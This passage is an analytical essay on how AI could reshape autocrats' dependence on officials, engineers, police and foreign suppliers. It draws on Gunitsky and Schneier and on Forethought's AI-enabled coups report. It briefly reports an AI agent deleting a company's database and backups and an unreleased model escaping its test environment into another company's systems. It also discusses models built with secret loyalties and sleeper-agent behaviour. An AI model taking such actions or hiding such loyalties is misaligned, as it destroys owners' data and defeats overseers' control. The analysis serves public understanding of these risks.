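- 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, with all five;
- 0.8^2, or 64 percent, if AI does the work of three of them.

The ruler could instead keep all five and watch them more closely. If that made each 95 percent likely to obey, the order would succeed 77 percent of the time, which is better than replacing three people. Doing both would raise the chance to 90 percent.

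However, soldiers rarely decide independently. If all five copy whatever the first one does, the order succeeds 80 percent of the time regardless of how many people it needs, and replacing three of them with AI gains the ruler nothing. Many orders can also be carried out by others when someone refuses. If any three of the five are enough and each decides independently, the chance of success is 94 percent even before AI replaces anyone. AI therefore helps a ruler most when he depends on people who decide for themselves and whom he cannot easily replace with other people.

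### Watching officials

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier describe both methods in *The AI Autocrat* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs. In a post about the article, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), Gunitsky calls them *monitoring* (watching subordinates more closely) and *substitution* (replacing them with machines). Either could ease the loyalty-competence trade-off. An able general is less risky to employ when the ruler can see what he is doing, and may not be needed at all if an able machine can do his job.

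Their main example of monitoring is Zero Trust, a Chinese system for catching corrupt officials. According to Gunitsky, it compared records from more than 150 government databases. This could reveal, for example, a change in an official's spending without relying on an informant, who might have personal reasons for accusing the official. The journalist Stephen Chen reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the system had helped catch 8,721 officials, although it ran in only 30 counties and cities.

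Local governments began to abandon Zero Trust in 2019. Gunitsky thinks this was probably because it worked too well for the officials it monitored. The officials also had a more legitimate objection, because even an honest official would have struggled to answer an unexplained accusation. Futurism's *Did it work too well?* reports that a researcher who had worked on the system said it was right in most cases but poor at explaining how it had reached its conclusions.

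The officials delayed this kind of monitoring but did not end it. In January 2025 investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, after AI flagged suspicious bidding for public projects. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to pass on to the people judging the bids. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a wider campaign that uses tools such as DeepSeek. A central government determined to watch its officials can evidently try again after they block one system.

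These cases concern corruption, which leaves traces in bank accounts and contracts, whereas disloyalty may leave none until a plot begins. Evidence of corruption is still useful to a ruler who worries about plots. If 60 of his 100 most senior officials have taken bribes, he can prosecute the three he distrusts and remind the other 57 that he has files on them too.

Civil servants may also disobey for good reasons. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that they can resist abuses of power by delaying orders, leaking documents or declining to cooperate, because politicians cannot fully see what officials think or do. Governments now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can merge records that used to sit in separate systems. An illiberal leader can therefore find and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa wants governments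 to update the laws that protect civil servants.

This danger is probably greatest under an elected leader who is dismantling the limits on his power, because he inherits officials he did not choose. Suppose 200 of a ministry's 10,000 officials are quietly delaying his orders. An AI assistant with access to the ministry's files could list the 500 officials who take longest to carry out orders. Many would be slow because they had difficult cases or too few colleagues. The leader might dismiss all 500 anyway, to frighten the rest. If he replaced them with loyalists who knew less about the work, he would again face the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

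Good disobedience is hard to protect without also protecting the bad kind. An official who can hide a delay from his minister may also be able to hide a bribe. A government can therefore introduce monitoring with public support, to fight corruption, and later use the same records to test officials' loyalty.

### Replacing officials

Two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at the state broadcaster Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Gunitsky and Schneier write that nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and a climate of fear. In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, the head of the state-funded network RT, gave another explanation when she said that AI had generated a growing number of RT's presenters. In Meduza's *At the margaritas of madness*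 (2024), she says that many are artificial.

Simonyan was pleased that RT's artificial presenters needed no salary and that the police would never search their homes. Eight months earlier, Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya had praised the Belarusian opposition's chatbot candidate for much the same reason, that nobody could arrest him. The opposition's artificial speaker protects a person from the state, whereas RT uses its presenters in place of people who might embarrass the state.

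RT's AI presenters may not prevent protests like Ovsyannikova's, though. She was an editor, and somebody still has to edit what an AI presenter reads out. An editor who opposed the war could give the presenter an anti-war script, and it would read it out. Simonyan is also one of Russia's chief propagandists, so she may be overstating how well the technology works.

Some governments have much larger plans. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, or slightly more. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, announced that it would move half of its government sectors and services to AI agents within two years. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said the agents would make decisions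 as well as carry them out (Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*).

The UAE could move half of its government services to AI without replacing half of its staff. The government also plans to train all federal employees, which suggests that it expects to keep many of them. News On AIR's *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* (2026) adds that the government will assess federal bodies on how quickly they adopt AI, which gives a department a reason to put a chatbot on its website and count the service as transformed. The deadline is in 2028, so the plan is evidence of what a ruler hopes for, but not yet much evidence of what AI can do for him.

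Democracies are also handing work to AI. In April 2026 the Trump administration disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the US federal government, 70 percent more than in the last year of Joe Biden's presidency. Schneier and Nathan Sanders say the list includes many plans to give AI sensitive government functions. The total does not measure how many officials AI has replaced, since many uses may only help officials work faster.

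The kind of work AI takes over matters more than the number of jobs. An agent might free a ruler from people who were likely to disobey him if it releases public money, draws up lists of people to deport or certifies an election result, but not if it renews driving licences.

AI systems can also do things their owners didn't want. Barath Raghavan and Schneier describe an AI agent that hit a problem during a routine task in April 2026 and deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and into another company's systems. Neither system refused its task, but both did serious damage while pursuing it. A human official might have asked what a badly worded order meant. A ruler with AI staff would face less disobedience but a greater risk of orders being carried out too literally.

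### The engineers who run the machines

AI systems still need people to build, repair and retrain them. Gunitsky and Schneier call these people "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and in the second century auctioned off the empire. A ruler who replaces thousands of officials with AI comes to depend on a few engineers whose work is too technical for him to judge.

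The engineers can decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, the leader of the Wagner mercenary group, sent his men towards Moscow, and Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky suggests that in a future mutiny such warnings will come through software. Engineers who had made a deal with the rebels could delay the alerts by a few hours. This sabotage would be harder to recognize than a soldier's public refusal to shoot, because it would look like an ordinary fault.

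The chance that an order succeeds depends on how likely each person is to obey, as well as on how many people must. Two engineers who are each 80 percent likely to obey leave the ruler better off than five equally reliable officials. But if each engineer is only 55 percent likely to obey, the chance that both do is about 30 percent, slightly lower than the roughly 33 percent chance that all five officials would.

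Russia has already made concessions to keep people with these skills. When computer specialists began to leave after the invasion, the government deferred their military service, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. It also spared IT workers from the mobilisation of September 2022. Gunitsky explains that a government cannot tell in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them, though Russia also needed programmers for its banks and factories. The concessions show that engineers can bargain for privileges, which takes much less power than deposing a president.

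Unlike the Praetorians, who had swords, engineers would need an ally with soldiers to overthrow a ruler. A ruler can also hire two separate teams and compare their reports. If each team has a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, and the teams have no contact, the chance that both are disloyal is only 1 percent. But hiring a second team doubles the number of engineers who know how his system works and could tell someone else.

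### Renting AI from abroad

Most authoritarian governments cannot build frontier models, so many of the people they depend on will be foreigners. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the data centre in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati plans rely on. In June 2026 an American order made Anthropic withdraw two models, which showed that a foreign government can cut off such a service within hours.

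Renting AI from a foreign company can appeal to a ruler who fears his own elite, because foreigners have no local following and no relatives in rival factions. Byzantine emperors employed the foreign soldiers of the Varangian Guard for this reason. In 2011, according to Gunitsky, Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid American security contractor Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. But the Varangians had no other protector, whereas an American AI company answers to the most powerful state in the world. Gunitsky concludes that renting may make a palace coup less likely while giving a foreign patron more influence.

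If a foreign supplier cut off access to its AI, the damage would depend on how far AI had replaced government staff. A ministry that still employs its clerks can go back to older methods for a month, but one that dismissed them two years ago may be unable to pay pensions or police salaries, and unpaid police are a danger to any ruler. A ruler could reduce his dependence on foreigners by keeping in reserve an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw, but he would then depend more on engineers at home to run it.

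Citizens benefit from foreign control only if the supplier or its government objects to what the ruler is doing. The United States has supported many friendly autocrats, and its stated reason for the June order was security. A ruler who rents American AI may be more likely to lose access over a trade dispute than for jailing his critics.

### From a flag to an arrest

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that they still rely on coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey. The title refers to the last stretch of a delivery, from the depot to the customer's door. Similarly, a security service that knows where a dissident lives still has to send someone there. Lian expects the costs to autocrats to rise.

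Better surveillance can make a ruler more dependent on police officers who can refuse orders. Suppose cameras identify 20,000 people at a march, and the police have 250 teams that can each make two arrests a day. Arresting everyone would take 40 days. If better software identified 40,000 people, the arrests would take 80 days, and officers would have twice as many chances to warn a neighbour or falsely report that nobody was at home. Officers who know how much the ruler needs them can also ask for more money.

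A government can impose some punishments from an office, without police, such as freezing a bank account, disconnecting a phone or cancelling a train ticket. Officials in Henan used red health codes to keep bank depositors away from a protest, though the codes still needed staff at stations and entrances to turn people away. Such measures work well against individuals who need a bank account or want to travel, but much less well against a crowd that has already filled a square.

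A ruler would have less to fear from these people if AI could repair and improve itself without engineers, or if robots could arrest or shoot people without a human operator.

| Who can refuse | If AI could maintain itself | If robots could use force |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's own engineers | They would matter much less | They would matter more, because they would also control weapons |
| Foreign suppliers | They could still cut off rented models, chips and computing power | They could also withhold robots, parts and updates |
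| Police and soldiers | They would matter as much as before | They would matter much less |

A ruler would need AI that runs itself and robots that can do people's work to stop depending on people at home who can refuse, and a domestic supply of chips and robots to stop depending on those abroad. Gunitsky does not expect AI to run itself in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that it soon would. Robots have further to go. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers, but accepts that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks. Armed drones are closer to use against crowds, because they can frighten people without having hands.

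AI that maintained itself would not give the ruler complete control either. He would understand its work no better than he understood the engineers' work, and nobody on his staff could check it for him.

### Coups without human supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider a future in which AI surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They acknowledge that this is far beyond the systems that existed when they published the report in April 2025. They describe three ways advanced AI could free a leader from relying on other people, and each could contribute to a coup on its own.

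A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He might not have to demand this loyalty openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival buys robots in a hurry and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out his illegal orders in some circumstances.

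Forethought expects war or the fear of war to overcome armies' caution about buying robots with such a flaw, though it does not expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default. Only part of the army would need to be automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

An authoritarian ruler faces less outside scrutiny than a president and can order that the robots obey him. But his generals would understand that the robots threatened their position. Local officials in China got rid of Zero Trust though it threatened only their illegal income, and generals have more to lose and more means of resisting. The ruler could be in the most danger after he announces the robots and before enough of them arrive.

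An AI system could appear to serve an institution while secretly working for one person. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, which armies might eventually buy. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real aim until they can act on it.

Forethought concedes that hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would currently be very difficult, because it takes a lot of technical work that colleagues could notice. Detection methods will also improve. The danger grows if AI takes over the development of new models, since few colleagues would be left to notice. It also grows if auditors have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting. This part of the argument has the least evidence behind it, because the sleeper agents show only that a model can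 conceal a behaviour researchers gave it on purpose, not that anyone could hide such a behaviour from an army's checks.

An AI with hidden loyalties could harm a ruler as much as help him. If he buys his AI from a foreign company, or lets a minister's engineers train it, he cannot be sure whom it would serve in a crisis.

A few people could have far better AI than everyone else. Forethought expects fewer companies to compete at the frontier as costs rise, and thinks governments may merge the remaining projects. Within each project, access could shrink to a few executives or officials, who would say the best models were too dangerous to share. Someone far ahead of everyone else in hacking might not need an army, because he could take over robots that other people had deployed.

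The main objection is that competitors catch up, and rivals with similar AI can stop one another. Since April 2025, Chinese companies and open-weight models have stayed within months of the best American models, so leading AI development has not narrowed to one or two projects. But developers have begun to reserve their most capable hacking models for approved customers, as Forethought predicted. A lead of a few months would also matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development.

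Critics have to answer all three parts of the argument, because refuting one doesn't refute the others. But all three depend on AI much more capable than today's, and the first two also require armies or governments to have adopted it widely. The report is better read as a warning about what to forbid in advance than as a forecast.

### What a palace rival could do

A ruler's subordinates could use the same methods against him. The security chief who runs the monitoring system sees its reports first and can delete his friends' names. An officer who commands a drone unit needs fewer men to join him if he turns against the ruler.

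AI could also help people plotting against a ruler, because they would need fewer accomplices who might inform on them. Suppose each accomplice has a 10 percent chance of reporting the plot. With five accomplices, the plot stays secret 59 percent of the time. If AI does the work of three of them, it stays secret 81 percent of the time. Insiders have removed most fallen dictators even though they had to recruit people, so plots that need fewer people could be a serious danger to rulers.

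The ruler does have the advantage of deciding who commands the machines when the state buys them, while a rival has to change that later without being noticed. To keep that advantage, he can divide control so that no general commands enough machines for a coup. Rulers have long divided their armies for the same reason, but divided armies fight badly. He can also keep the final authority for himself, but then anyone who steals his credentials, or controls access to him when he is ill, may control all the machines.

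Replacing soldiers with machines could therefore make coup attempts rarer but more likely to succeed. If the troops are human, a plotter who captures the palace still has to win over those outside the capital, but capturing the palace may be enough if the troops are machines that obey whoever holds the right codes.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Citizens could lose their power to refuse even if nobody intends it. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and cooperate. It argues that as AI takes over more of this work, governments will have less reason to care what citizens want. Each step, such as automating an office to save money, may look sensible.

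If a government gets 70 percent of its revenue from taxes on ordinary people's wages and purchases, a general strike that halves what people earn and spend costs it 35 percent of its revenue. If companies run by AI come to supply 70 percent and ordinary people only 30 percent, the same strike costs it 15 percent. The strikers suffer just as much in both cases, but the government can wait much longer in the second.

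Rulers with oil depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they are a partial precedent for rulers with AI. Oil has not always kept them in power. Iran's oil workers went on strike in 1978 and helped to bring down the Shah, because the state still needed people to pump the oil. Qaddafi was overthrown despite Libya's oil. An economy run by AI might have even fewer people who could stop it, but there would still be some at power stations and data centres until machines could do those jobs too.

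Xu found that Chinese counties with better surveillance spent less on welfare, which fits the argument on a smaller scale. But those counties still needed their residents to work, so his study is not evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's labor.

The argument also does not rule out citizens using their power before they lose it. Voters in a democracy could demand a share of the income from AI, or a legal right to public services, while politicians still need their votes and work. People under an authoritarian ruler have fewer ways to make such a bargain, and he could break it later. Even if he did not need their work, crowds would remain dangerous to him unless he also had machines to stop them.

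### AI and companies that refuse

If AI replaces people who might refuse, developers could build AI that refuses in their place. Forethought wants developers to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that describe how a model should behave. Military AI would sometimes have to reject an order even when a leader insisted that the order was legal.

Requiring military AI to refuse illegal orders is difficult in practice. In a constitutional crisis, the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about what the law requires, and an army may not want a weapon that decides between them. An authoritarian ruler can get around the requirement simply by changing the law. He could also take an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.

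Soldiers make at least some decisions separately, and a few who refuse an order may persuade the rest, whereas copies of one AI model that receive the same order will probably all respond in the same way. A safeguard against helping with a coup would therefore stop the coup at once if it worked, but if someone found a way past it, there may be no copies left that refuse.

Buying military robots from several companies is meant to make a coup harder, but it can make one easier. Suppose three companies each supply a third of an army's robots, and each company's robots independently have a 20 percent chance of obeying an order to seize the capital. If the plotter needs all three groups, his chance is 0.2^3, or under 1 percent. If he needs only one, the chance that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49 percent, compared with 20 percent if a single company supplied all the robots. This calculation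 ignores the possibility that the other groups would fight back. Having several suppliers is safest when each group of robots is too small to take the capital, so Forethought proposes that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Forethought also wants developers to share their most capable systems with several independent groups and to let outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties. Courts and legislatures with AI as good as the government's could at least understand how the government was using its own. A ruler also has reason to want inspections, since a model might be secretly loyal to his rival, but he would choose the inspectors and keep the results to himself. Forethought says its analysis of these remedies is specific to democracies, and accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of them while seizing power. These remedies are therefore more useful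 for stopping an elected leader early than for weakening a dictator.

AI companies can also refuse a government, as Anthropic did in early 2026. The US Department of War wanted to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies in the name of national defence. When Anthropic still refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can also deter other customers. The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits.

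The dispute shows that a supplier can refuse a powerful government and stay in business. Anthropic could explain its reasons in public, sell to other customers and challenge the designation in court. A Chinese company that turned down its own government would have much less protection. The dispute is weaker evidence that refusing can stop a government, because the department had another supplier within hours. If OpenAI's limits are as strict as it says, Anthropic's position partly prevailed, but that depends on how the department reads the agreement and whether outsiders can check its compliance.

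Competition between AI companies makes exclusive access less likely, but it also makes each company's refusal less effective. If only one company could supply what a leader wanted, he might face a 70 percent chance of refusal. If five companies could supply it, and each independently had a 70 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all five would refuse would be only about 17 percent. A law requiring every supplier to refuse would prevent him from turning to another company, but only in a country where he cannot rewrite the law.
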